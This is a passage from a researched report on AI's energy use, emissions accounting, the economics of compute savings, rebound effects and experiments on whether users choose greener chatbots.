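One difficulty is deciding which equipment to count. Of Google's 0.24 Wh, the AI chips use 58%, the other processors and memory 25%, idle machines 10% and data-centre overhead 8%. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. They also found that two public benchmarks that made different choices of this kind give per-prompt energy figures that differ sixfold for the same Llama model.

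Emissions figures also depend on the accounting method. A location-based figure uses the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies the data centre. In a market-based figure, the company can subtract clean power it has bought, including through renewable certificates, which are tradable proofs that a generator somewhere produced a unit of renewable electricity. Wan and colleagues cite Meta, which put the emissions from training its model at 1,999 tonnes under the location-based method and zero under the market-based one.

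Google uses the market-based method and Mistral the location-based one. In 2024 Google's electricity averaged 345 g of emissions per kWh under the location-based method and 94 g under the market-based one. With the location-based value, Google's median prompt would cause about 0.09 g of emissions, and Mistral's reply would cause about 12 times as much instead of 38 times. The remaining gap may reflect longer answers, a larger model or the way each company counted hardware, but neither publishes enough detail to tell. The water figures differ even more. Google counts only the water its data centres consume for cooling, while Mistral's study also covers upstream effects such as making servers.

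The companies' figures also describe different requests. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt and reported that model's average. They chose the median because a small share of prompts, some of them very long, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median fairly represents a typical request, but multiplying it by the number of requests doesn't give the total energy used. Suppose 90 out of 100 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and ten long ones use 4 Wh each. The median is 0.24 Wh but the average is 0.62 Wh, so a total based on the median would miss more than half of the energy. Mytton adds in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google doesn't precisely define a prompt.

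Figures like these also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because of better models, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Vahdat and Dean (2025) state in Google's own summary, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, that no independent third party has verified the data. Two outside consultancies reviewed Mistral's study.

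Companies have added little since. Brainpool AI's review of leading models calls Google's per-prompt figure the only detailed one and reports that Anthropic has disclosed nothing. *38 000 запросов ChatGPT равны одному миндалю?* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in September 2026 Altman compared the water for 38,000 ChatGPT queries to the water for one almond. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this claim. At the 2025 rate, 38,000 queries use about 12 litres, a common estimate for growing one almond, so the comparison may only restate the old figure.

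The best recent evidence comes from outside estimates. A 2026 Microsoft Research study, summarised by IntuitionLabs, estimated that the median chatbot query uses 0.31 Wh, while a long answer from a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, uses 3.91 Wh. Separate estimates for short text answers cluster around a third of a watt-hour, although the companies' figures are too different to rank against each other.

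### Is a request too small to matter?

Some writers conclude that teams are right to give AI's energy use a low priority. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A microwave uses more in ten seconds. An average American household, which uses about 29 kWh a day, would have to send over 400 messages a day to raise its consumption by 1%. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, found both many detailed, heavily sourced explainers that make this argument and equally informed pleas to use AI more sparingly.

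The argument is a good answer to someone who feels guilty about using a chatbot, and it holds for many organisations too. If the insurer's chatbot gave a million short answers a day at 0.3 Wh each, it would use about 110 MWh a year, as much as ten American households. A company with offices and vehicles almost certainly has larger sources of emissions to deal with first.

Longer tasks use more energy. The same million daily requests would use about 1,430 MWh a year, as much as 135 households, if each needed the long reasoning answer in the Microsoft estimate. Coding agents, which read and write large amounts of text while programming, use even more per person. In January 2026, Willison reported one heavy user's estimate that their daily use equalled about 4,400 typical queries, or one run of a dishwasher. A thousand such programmers would use about 330 MWh over 250 working days. That is still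 modest for a company of that size, but three times as much as the chatbot that answers a million customers a day.

The argument does not hold for AI as a whole. Ten billion short answers a day, more than one for every person on Earth, would use about 1.1 TWh a year at 0.3 Wh each. That is less than 1% of the roughly 170 TWh that data centres designed for AI used in 2025. Nearly all of their electricity must therefore go to other work, such as training, experiments, agents, video and the systems that choose what people see online. Google's and OpenAI's per-prompt figures cover none of this work.

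Ostrovsky, who argues that individual footprints are small, also expects the total to grow fast. If the trend continues, AI data centres in the United States could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, accused Google of drawing attention away from this scale by comparing a prompt to nine seconds of television, since almost nobody sends just one prompt.

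Low priority is thus easier to defend for a deployer with light use than for a provider, which decides how large its models are and how much it trains. Even the deployer needs a rough estimate before it can call its use light. Luccioni and colleagues suggest that organisations set thresholds for an AI system's energy intensity and usage, and examine only the systems that exceed them. A deployer can make a good enough estimate from token counts and a public range such as CLEER's. If the top of the range is still trivial beside its other emissions, the deployer can stop there. Otherwise, better data is worth asking for.

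### The gap between IT and sustainability staff

One Dutch interviewee described a gap between IT and sustainability staff, and part of that gap is a lack of shared units. IT staff track tokens, response times and bills, while sustainability staff add up tonnes of emissions over a year. Converting tokens into emissions requires each model's energy use per token and the carbon intensity of its electricity, and for a rented model the provider holds both figures.

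Accountants who have no data from a supplier often multiply the company's spending with that supplier by an average emissions factor for the supplier's industry. This gives them a figure to report, but engineers can't act on it. If they move the company's AI requests to a region with cleaner electricity at the same price, the reported emissions stay the same. If the cloud provider cuts its prices, the reported emissions fall even though the chips do the same work.

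The Sustainable AI Group plans to supply emissions factors for each model to both carbon-accounting software and the monitoring tools that engineers use, which would let the users of both work from the same numbers. Providers' own data would be better, though someone would still have to decide how to divide the energy used by shared and idle machines among customers. In *Why carbon attribution is the next data centre sustainability challenge*, the law firm Pinsent Masons describes how to divide this energy and who must report the result as the next problem for data centres.

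Data alone would not make teams act. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*. The specialists treated sustainability as a possible reason to limit AI, but they lacked in-house expertise and depended on vendors. Staff also need a reason to use the data. One company in the Dutch study could already have converted its token counts into emissions but had not done so.

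## Does using less energy save a company enough money to matter?

A company saves a lot of money when it needs fewer hours of processing, because it can rent or buy fewer chips. It saves very little when it runs the same chips for the same time on less electricity, because electricity makes up only a few per cent of the cost of compute.

### Saving compute pays

The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, rented for about $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, based on completed rentals at "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, a server with eight of these chips costs about $190,000 a year, so a team that halves the processing each request needs can save about $95,000 a year or serve twice as many requests for the same money.

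For much of 2026, chips were also hard to get. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared renting a cluster of them to buying drugs. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the rent for Nvidia's older H100 chip on Ornn, a trading platform for compute, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September. Older chips usually get cheaper, but companies that could not get enough of the newest ones were turning to the H100 instead. In such a shortage, an efficient team can take on work it could not otherwise do at any price.

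The shortage eased in late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), relays its main finding, that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks. It says that new American export controls left surplus chips in the United States, while more expensive financing and delays in building data centres reduced demand. Elon Musk, however, said that prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. Where rents do fall by 40%, a team saves 40% less money for each hour of processing it gives up.

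Engineers respond to these costs. All eight people whom De Martino and colleagues interviewed wanted to cut energy use and training time, which also lowered their development costs. One would give up two percentage points of accuracy to use a 4 GB model instead of an 8 GB one, "so I don't have to get the bigger machine". Two stopped training once a model was accurate enough for the business, as did 23% of the survey respondents. Five started from existing models, as did 31% of the survey respondents, partly because that costs less than training from scratch.

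Energy can be valuable when it comes from a battery. Another of the eight engineers builds systems for drones that fly for an hour and 45 minutes with a 15-watt computer on board. A 10-watt computer would add seven minutes to each flight. The engineer said that if the drones could fly for two hours, two of them might cover an area that now takes three. The electricity saved is worth a fraction of a cent, far less than the cost of a drone.

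The Dutch interviews are weak evidence that people act on costs they can see. Of the four interviewees who tracked tokens, three had taken some step that cut computing, such as using a smaller model or caching results. Only two of the other seven had done so. The sample is tiny, and a cost-conscious team might track tokens and cut computing without one causing the other.

### Electricity is a small part of the price

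A worked example shows why a lower electricity bill has so little influence. Suppose a company rents one H100 for an hour, under these assumptions:

- The chip, its share of the other equipment and the cooling use 1.2 kWh.
- Electricity costs $0.08 per kWh.
- The grid emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh.
- The rent is $2.50, a little below the October price.

The 1.2 kWh covers more than the chip, which uses at most about 0.7 kWh an hour. The other parts of the server, the network equipment and the cooling add to the total, according to a breakdown of data-centre power by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's development.

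electricity: 1.2 kWh × $0.08 = $0.096, or 3.8% of the rent

emissions: 1.2 kWh × 0.4 kg = 0.48 kg of CO2

carbon price of $100 a tonne: 0.00048 tonnes × $100 = $0.048, or 1.9% of the rent

The carbon price raises the cost of power by half but the cost of compute by less than 2%. On Ornn's figures, the price of renting an H100 rose by 59 cents in the month to early September, 12 times the carbon charge. A customer would struggle to notice the charge among ordinary price movements.

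The result holds over a wide range of rents:

| Rent per hour | Electricity as a share of rent | $100 carbon price as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 (40% below the example) | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| $2.50 (the example) | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| $3.53 (advertised prices, October 2026) | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Higher electricity prices would not change this much either. At $0.20 per kWh, power would cost $0.24 an hour, still less than a tenth of the $2.50 hourly rent. A carbon price would have to be about $520 a tonne to raise that rent by 10%.

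In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated what it cost to develop several leading models, spreading the price of the hardware over its working life. Energy made up 2–6% of the total and hardware 47–64%. Staff accounted for most of the rest.

Epoch AI has since modelled a data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, built around newer Nvidia chips. The centre costs about $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Epoch assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh, the PUE is 1.14 and the equipment runs at 71% of capacity, which implies an annual electricity bill of about $590,000 per megawatt, or 7% of the total. This share is higher than in the rental example partly because an owner doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. It also depends on how long the chips last. The whole centre would cost about $13 billion a year if the chips lasted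 three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven, so energy's share would range from about 4.5% to 8.5%.

Even a small percentage saving can be worth pursuing when a company's costs are very large. The same 1 GW centre would spend about $590 million a year on electricity, and a carbon price of $100 per tonne would add about $280 million on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh. Lowering the PUE from 1.14 to 1.10 would save about $21 million a year, which is only 0.2% of the centre's costs but enough to pay many engineers. A start-up that rents eight chips would save less than $300 a year from the same improvement, and only if the cloud company passed the saving on.

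### Practices that cost more than they save

In the example, a company that avoids an hour of processing saves $2.50 in chip rent, 26 times the cost of the electricity. This ratio also makes any practice that saves electricity by using more chip time less financially attractive.

Engineers can limit the power a chip draws, which makes it work a little more slowly but often cuts the energy it needs for a job. Suppose a limit reduces power by 20% and makes a 100-hour job take 5% longer. Energy use falls from 120 kWh to about 101 kWh, which saves $1.54 and 7.7 kg of CO2, but the extra five hours cost $12.50 in chip rental. Even if the renter received the whole electricity saving, the carbon price would have to exceed $1,400 a tonne for the limit to save money.

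Waiting for clean power has the same problem. If a company has rented a chip for a month and leaves it idle for an hour until the wind picks up, that hour costs $2.50. Under a carbon price of $100 per tonne, running the chip for an hour on a grid that emits 0.05 kg of CO2 per kWh instead of 0.4 kg saves 4.2 cents. The chip would have to run for about 60 hours on the cleaner grid to make up for one idle hour.

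Moving the job to a cleaner region without delaying it can be worthwhile if the rent there is the same. The gain is then only 4.2 cents, and a 2% higher rent in the cleaner region would cancel it.

### Who gets the saving

In many companies, the person who could reduce energy use would not receive even these small savings. This is called a split incentive, and it takes several forms in AI.

Flat subscriptions give users, who decide what to ask and how often, no financial incentive to be efficient. An employer pays a fixed monthly fee for each member of staff, so a hundred long requests cost it no more than one short question. The provider pays for the extra compute, so it has as much reason as ever to be efficient, for example by routing easy requests to small models or capping heavy use.

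Cloud billing also splits the costs and savings between different companies. A company that rents a chip usually pays by the hour, whatever the chip does in that hour. If the company limits the chip's power, the cloud company or the data-centre operator keeps the $1.54 while the renter pays the extra $12.50. Bills for models used over the internet are even less connected to energy because they charge by the token. A founder whom Sampatsing and colleagues interviewed said that customers pay Google or OpenAI "a certain price" without seeing the energy behind it. Customers who pay by the token can save money by sending less text or choosing a cheaper model, but they aren't rewarded for choosing the provider with the cleanest electricity. Luccioni and colleagues found that most providers publish too little for customers to identify that provider anyway.

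Within a company, too, the team that chooses a model may not be the one whose budget pays for it, especially where a central IT department holds the cloud contract. Managers mostly judge the team on whether the product works and arrives on time. Some practitioners surveyed by De Martino and colleagues wrote that sustainability work can slow development and produce less accurate models.

Those fears can be financially sound. Suppose a new feature is expected to earn $10,000 a day, and a team delays it by a week to make the model more efficient. The delay costs $70,000, enough to rent an H100 for 28,000 hours, or three of them for a year. The delay is worthwhile if the team will use hundreds of chips for years, but the manager is right to refuse it if the team will use only two. Fears about losing accuracy can be sound too, since one wrong answer about an insurance policy could cost an insurer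 more than it saves on thousands of cheaper answers.

### The energy-efficiency gap

Companies and households often pass up energy savings that look profitable. Economists call this the energy-efficiency gap, and were debating it long before AI used much electricity. In *The energy-efficiency gap* (1994), Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins asked why people don't buy insulation, lighting and motors that seem to pay for themselves.

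Companies with professional managers also pass up energy savings that seem worthwhile. Soren Anderson and Richard Newell, in *Information programs for technology adoption* (2004), studied American manufacturing plants that had received government-sponsored energy audits. The plants carried out only about half of the recommended projects. Their choices implied that they wanted an annual return of 50–100%, far more than a company normally expects from an investment.

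Some economists think companies miss energy savings that look profitable because of market failures, chiefly missing information and split incentives. If so, the savings are real, and a rule that made bills clearer or changed who pays could help companies achieve them. Others think people overlook small costs. A manager may never check the electricity cost if it is only 4% of the compute bill, even if a few hours' work would reduce it.

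A third group doubts that the gap is as large as engineers claim, because engineers' calculations leave out hidden costs such as staff time, disruption and the risk that something stops working. The predicted savings may also be too high. Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram tested this on a home insulation programme in Michigan in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018). The work cost about twice the value of the energy it saved, although the programme's model had predicted much larger savings. On this view, many people who turn down efficiency measures are making a sensible choice.

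All three explanations probably apply to AI, but to different practices. When a renter declines to limit a chip's power, there is no gap to explain, because limiting it would lose the renter money. The externality remains, but better information would not change the renter's decision.

Wasted computing is a better candidate for a true gap. A company that sends every easy question to its largest model is paying for chip time it does not need, and its bill shows the amount. Inattention and hidden costs are more likely reasons than missing information about energy, which cannot explain waste that already appears on the bill. Before switching to a smaller model, somebody has to test it on the company's own questions. They then have to keep testing as models change and take the blame if a customer gets a bad answer. A team with a small bill may reasonably decide the switch is not worth its time.

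Survey figures cannot show how large the gap is. About a third of the practitioners surveyed by De Martino and colleagues had adopted lighter model designs, but nobody knows how many of the others would have saved money by doing so. To find out, researchers would have to compare the full cost of a change, including staff time, with what it saved.

### When cheaper AI uses more energy

Even when a company saves compute, the world's electricity use may not fall. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal power worth using for more purposes. Extra use caused by greater efficiency is called the rebound effect. When it is so strong that total use rises, people often call it Jevons' paradox.

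Economists distinguish several kinds of rebound. In direct rebound, people use more of the thing that became cheaper. In indirect rebound, they spend the saved money or time on something else that uses energy. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, gives the example of a household robot whose owner uses the free time to travel. Rebound can also occur across the whole economy, as cheaper energy services change which industries grow.

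Whether direct rebound cancels a saving depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant at *E*, halving the price multiplies use by 2 to the power *E*. With an elasticity of 1, use doubles, which cancels a halving of the energy per task. Total energy falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

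No published estimate of this elasticity exists for AI computing, but *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper about cryptocurrency systems that perform useful calculations, collects the nearest equivalents. One study estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, and a recent one estimated about 0.5 for cloud demand. These figures are on opposite sides of the threshold. The table applies both to the rental example, assuming that the cloud company passes all savings on to its customers.

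| Change | Fall in price | Total energy if elasticity is 0.5 | Total energy if elasticity is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the electricity, same chip time | 2% | Falls 50% | Falls 49% |
| Halve the chip time | 50% | Falls 29% | Rises 15% |

The practices that save companies the most money are therefore also the most likely to cause a rebound, in which lower prices increase demand and offset some of the environmental benefit. Saving only electricity hardly changes the price of AI, so it hardly changes demand. A cleaner grid cuts emissions without making AI cheaper. Companies have little financial reason to adopt such practices, but when they do, higher demand offsets less of the benefit.

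*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models is especially elastic. These models can often give better answers if they use more compute on the same question, so there is no obvious point at which users have enough. A company that makes its reasoning model twice as efficient can run it for twice as long on each question and sell the result as an improvement.

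Other uses do reach a limit. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) lists conditions under which making it cheaper to check the quality of work with AI would not lead to much more checking. Demand may already be satisfied, extra checks may add little, the law may limit automation, or people may not trust the results. Staff may also cost more than the model. If an insurer spends $2 on a person's time and 10 cents on AI to review a claim, halving the price of the AI makes the review only about 2% cheaper. Cheaper software also doesn't increase the number of claims.

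Power shortages make rebound much more likely. In a data centre that has used up its power supply, a saved kilowatt-hour can either stay unused, which saves 8 cents, or help to run another chip. In the rental example, each kilowatt-hour supports about $2.08 of rent. The operator has to buy the extra chip, but if customers are waiting, it will usually do so. It then does more computing with the same electricity use and emissions. Cottier and colleagues similarly caution that energy's small share of costs does not mean developers can easily get the power they need. Efficiency helps these operators mainly by letting them grow within a fixed power supply.

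### What has happened since 2025

Total energy use has grown despite large gains in efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year, but the power needed to train the most advanced models was doubling annually as of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its power capacity has doubled every ten months. At those rates, computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold in a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, so efficiency has slowed the growth in power but not stopped it.

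Data centres of all kinds used about 270 TWh of electricity in 2020, according to IEA figures charted by Our World in Data, and 485 TWh in 2025. AI data centres' electricity use grew by 50% in 2025, while the energy used per AI task fell tenfold a year. If the tasks themselves had not changed, this would mean that companies ran 15 times as many of them as in 2024, but many tasks also became more demanding.

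Earlier experience was more encouraging. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites figures from the years before the current AI boom, when the work done by data centres grew by 340% and their energy use grew by only 20–70%. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61–73%. Much of the gain came from moving work from companies' own inefficient server rooms to large cloud centres. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI developers already use such centres, so they cannot make that move again.

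This does not prove that efficiency caused the growth. *Expert Assessment* calls rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms of environmental harm from AI, and says companies systematically reinvest their savings in expansion. They clearly do reinvest, but they would also have built more data centres because models became more capable, investors supplied the money and competitors were building too. To measure rebound, researchers need to know how much AI people would have used if it had stayed expensive, and the growth figures do not show this.

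The fall in chip rents in late 2026 may offer a better test of how strongly demand for computing responds to price. Export controls pushed rents down independently of how much computing American customers wanted, so a rise in use afterwards would suggest that lower prices increase demand. The test will be imperfect because higher borrowing costs were reducing demand at the same time.

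## Do customers want sustainable AI, and will they give anything up for it?

Customers could give a company a reason to adopt green practices that save it no money, by choosing greener products or paying more for them. Many practitioners doubt that customers will. In the survey by De Martino and colleagues, 28% of respondents reported a lack of customer demand.

"Customer" can mean an individual chatbot user or an organisation that buys AI services. Individuals usually pay nothing or a flat monthly fee, and notice a greener option mainly if the answers get slower or worse. Organisations usually pay for what they use, can negotiate contracts and may have to report emissions from their supply chains. Researchers have run experiments on chatbot users, but the evidence about organisations is mostly indirect.

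### What people choose when they can see the energy use

König, Wurster and Siewert (2021), in *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between personal AI assistants with varying features. This method, called conjoint analysis, lets researchers work out how much each feature matters to people. Respondents hardly cared about energy efficiency. They did value explainable AI, which shows users how it reaches its results, but a small cost was enough to cancel that advantage. The researchers concluded that consumer demand was unlikely to bring about sustainable AI and that regulation was needed. They ran the study before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, at a time when far fewer people had used a capable AI assistant.

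Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) described a similar experiment with 833 Japanese adults, in which the AI assistants differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy consumption. Participants valued transparency above performance, and Osaka University reports that they valued performance above environmental sustainability.

A simple energy label had a much larger effect in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), which tested it on 365 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant chose between two fictional chatbot models with the same name, one rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three. The control group saw only the stars. The other group also saw an energy rating for each model, on an A to G scale like the one on European fridges. The five-star model had an F and the three-star model had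 a B.

Without the label, 4.7% of participants (about 9 of 192) chose the efficient three-star model. With it, 39.3% (68 of 173) did, while 61% still chose the model rated F. Klesel and Messer report that the label raised the odds of choosing the efficient model almost 13-fold. Odds are the number of people who chose an option divided by the number who did not, so they can rise much faster than the share, which rose about eightfold here.

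These results may differ partly because participants saw different numbers of features. The German and Japanese participants weighed energy use against several other features, while Klesel and Messer's participants knew only two facts about each model, one of which was a bad energy grade.

Starke, Dauth and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*. They showed 93 people, more than half of them students, mock-up chatbot options that varied in processing time, output quality and environmental impact. Some participants also saw a picture of a plant that was living, drooping or dead, depending on the option's environmental impact. The picture raised the share of low-impact choices from 17.8% to 23.8%.

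Both shares are lower than random choice would produce. Each question offered three options drawn at random from a set of nine, three of which had a low impact, so someone picking blindly would have chosen a low-impact option a third of the time. Participants avoided these options even with the plant in view, probably because none of them offered high quality.

### What people say and what they do

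Many people support greener AI until it costs them something. Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, surveyed 77 chatbot users, most of whom worked in software, research or education. The more a proposal asked of respondents, the fewer supported it:

| Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise chatbots to use less energy | 84.4% | Not given |
| Offer an energy-efficient mode | 68.8% | 15.6% |
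| Use an efficient model even if it performs worse | 39.0% | 31.2% |
| Pay to offset the emissions | 31.2% | 44.2% |
| Limit use according to energy impact | 29.9% | 32.5% |

The actual cost of offsetting is too small to explain the opposition to offset payments. Prompts sent to the most powerful model in the researchers' later trial used an estimated 2.1 Wh each on average. Someone who sent 1,200 such prompts a year on a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh would cause roughly one kilogram of emissions, and offsetting that would cost about ten cents at $100 a tonne. Respondents may not have known this, or may have thought that somebody else should pay. Of the 24 who suggested in their own words how to make AI sustainable, 11 wanted better infrastructure or green energy in data centres. People who want providers to fix the problem at no cost to users want sustainable AI, but they give providers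 no commercial reason to supply it.

The gap between stated and actual preferences is clearest for delay. Participants in the mock-up experiment by Starke and colleagues chose slow options 33% of the time, the rate expected from random choice, so slowness hardly seemed to put them off, but they never had to wait. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Slow Down*, gave 89 American computer science students a working chatbot with a default mode and five "eco" modes that were actually slower. Participants preferred the mildest eco mode to the default about 45% of the time, and the slowest less than 5%. Students with strong environmental values were more willing to use the mildest mode, but this difference faded as the delays grew.

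Of the students, 22.5% said they were likely to use such a system regularly, and 65% said they were unlikely to. The study probably overstates demand, because the students were taking a compulsory ethics course, teaching assistants helped run the sessions, and the menu labelled the modes "eco".

The estimated carbon savings were also implausibly large. Kim and colleagues estimated that the mildest mode saved about 12 g of CO2 per request, but a whole prompt to the most powerful model in the trial by Patkar and colleagues would cause only about 0.8 g. This is probably because Kim and colleagues assumed a default in which four chips handle one request at a time, whereas commercial services group many requests together. Most students turned down the slower modes even with the savings overstated.

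The settings that Kim and colleagues published also show how much chip time each mode would save. In the table, chip time per token is the time per token multiplied by the number of chips, then divided by the number of requests they handle together.

| Mode | Time per token, compared with the default | Chip time per request, compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Eco 1 | 1.9 times | 95% |
| Eco 2 | 3.8 times | 23% |
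| Eco 3 | 4.8 times | 8% |
| Eco 4 | 6.0 times | 5% |
| Eco 5 | 10.3 times | 4% |

The mode that students accepted most often saved only about 5% of the chip time. Most of its carbon saving came from sending requests to a region with cleaner electricity, which cut emissions per kilowatt-hour by 22% and delayed the answer by an estimated 0.15 seconds. A company could make that change alone, and few users would notice. Eco 2 would save over three-quarters of the chip time, and so save the provider money, but answers would arrive almost four times more slowly. The experiment did not test whether students would accept that delay for a lower price.

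Telling people about their footprint did not reliably reduce their use of AI either. In *GPTFOOTPRINT*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that displayed the energy and water behind each user's ChatGPT queries and suggested a break after every seven. Nine students used it for a week. They said they had learned a lot, and several felt guilty, but one called the information "Not upsetting enough to swear off ChatGPT altogether". Their total queries rose by 18.6%, with four students using ChatGPT more, four using it less and one not changing.

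The week was short, and one student had an unusual amount of writing to do, so the rise means little. But the extension used an estimate of 2.9 Wh per query, more than eight times OpenAI's figure for an average query, and the group did not cut back even with this exaggerated estimate.

In a five-day trial by Patkar and colleagues, eleven people used a chatbot for their normal work and could switch between an energy-efficient, a balanced and a high-performance mode. They sent 56% of their 278 prompts in the efficient mode. The researchers estimate that the chatbot used 165 Wh, 47% less than if every prompt had gone to the high-performance mode.

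The size of that saving depends on the comparison. By the researchers' formula, the same prompts would have used about 42 Wh if everyone had stayed in the balanced mode. Participants chose the high-performance mode for a quarter of their prompts, and those prompts accounted for 89% of the energy. Adding these three modes to a chatbot that already used a medium-sized model by default could raise its energy use. The participants also came from the researchers' own networks and answered questions about energy awareness every day, which probably encouraged them to choose the efficient mode.

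Requiring extra effort from users may change their behaviour more than giving them information. *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use for environmental protection, research shows* (Lundeberg, 2026) reports a study of image generation led by Cheng Chen of Oregon State University. Messages about AI's environmental effects raised users' trust but tended not to affect their intention to use AI responsibly. Requiring users to search for existing images and describe what they wanted in detail strengthened that intention. The result concerns only intentions. A company that earns more from heavier use also has little reason to make its product harder to use.

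### What a green option could cost the company that offers it

A company that offers a greener model may find that customers like it less. In an experiment by Klesel and Messer, both options ran on GPT-4o mini, but people who had chosen the three-star, energy-efficient option rated their satisfaction at a median of 5.33, against 6.00 for people who had chosen the five-star one. They also rated its quality lower, at 5.00 against 5.33.

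Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that people who expected worse answers judged them to be worse. That is plausible but unproven, because participants picked their own model, and those who chose the efficient one may have differed in other ways, such as being harder to please. Researchers would have to assign the labels at random to separate the two explanations. The effect may also have come from the three stars rather than the energy grade. If so, a company could avoid some of the disappointment by promoting a small model's speed instead of advertising its weakness.

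Dissatisfaction matters to a company because customers can leave. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and serving each of them costs the company $5 a month with a large model and an eighth of that with a small one. If an energy label moves 350 of them to the small model, the company saves about $1,530 a month. It loses about $19 a month for each of them who then cancels, so about 80 cancellations would wipe out the saving. If people use the chatbot so little that serving each of them with the large model costs only $1 a month, the saving falls to about $306, and about 15 cancellations would wipe it out. No experiment has measured how many people would cancel.

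Klesel and Messer suggest two ways to avoid relying on users' choices. A company can make the small model the default, or it can automatically route each request to the smallest model that can handle it. With routing, users see no label that could lower their expectations, and the company saves money whether or not anyone asked for sustainable AI. Routing is still risky if the small model's answers are noticeably worse.

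A company might also gain more from a green reputation than from a greener product. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,142 Americans to read a positive message about AI and the environment, a negative one or none. The negative message lowered people's stated intention to use AI by about nine points on the survey's scale, but did not significantly change their intention to buy a premium chatbot subscription. The positive message raised the intention to buy by eight points, although it was mainly about AI that saves energy in buildings, which has little to do with chatbots.

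The negative message also increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, by about five points on a 200-point scale. Some people may therefore respond to AI's footprint more by supporting regulation than by changing what they buy. All of these are stated intentions, and Brodeur and colleagues did not check what participants later bought.

### Organisations that buy AI

Nobody in these experiments was buying AI for an employer. The most direct evidence of demand from organisations would be contracts, such as a tender that scored providers on their emissions. Supplier questionnaires are weaker evidence, because a buyer may never use the answers. The practitioner studies are weaker still, since they report what sellers believe about their clients and what buyers complain about to researchers.

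Sellers mostly report that customers are indifferent. They include about half of the developers without an energy goal in the survey by Weber and colleagues, and several practitioners in the King's College study. Buyers themselves are less clearly indifferent, since the Dutch interviewees complained most often that large AI companies lacked openness or responsibility. This shows that some buyers are interested, but not that they would pay more or change provider.

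The BBC, Sky, Netflix and Spotify helped to fund the Carbon Trust's work on measuring the emissions of AI video, which is stronger evidence of customer interest than a complaint. But a company can pay for better measurements without making them a condition of purchase, and these four are large media companies that may be more exposed to public criticism than the average buyer.

Providers' disclosures are also mixed evidence of customer demand. IBM and Writer are two of the few companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index that published any footprint for training. Both sell AI mainly to businesses, so their customers may have asked for the figures. But Amazon and Anthropic also sell to businesses and published none.

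Supply-chain reporting gives buyers a limited reason to ask AI providers about their emissions. Under the usual accounting rules, a company's supply-chain emissions include those from the services it buys, so an insurer that rents a chatbot model should count a share of the provider's emissions. But the insurer can estimate that share from its spending, which requires no contact with the provider and gives no credit for choosing a cleaner one. Reporting rules therefore create demand for providers' figures only where buyers need something better than an estimate based on averages.

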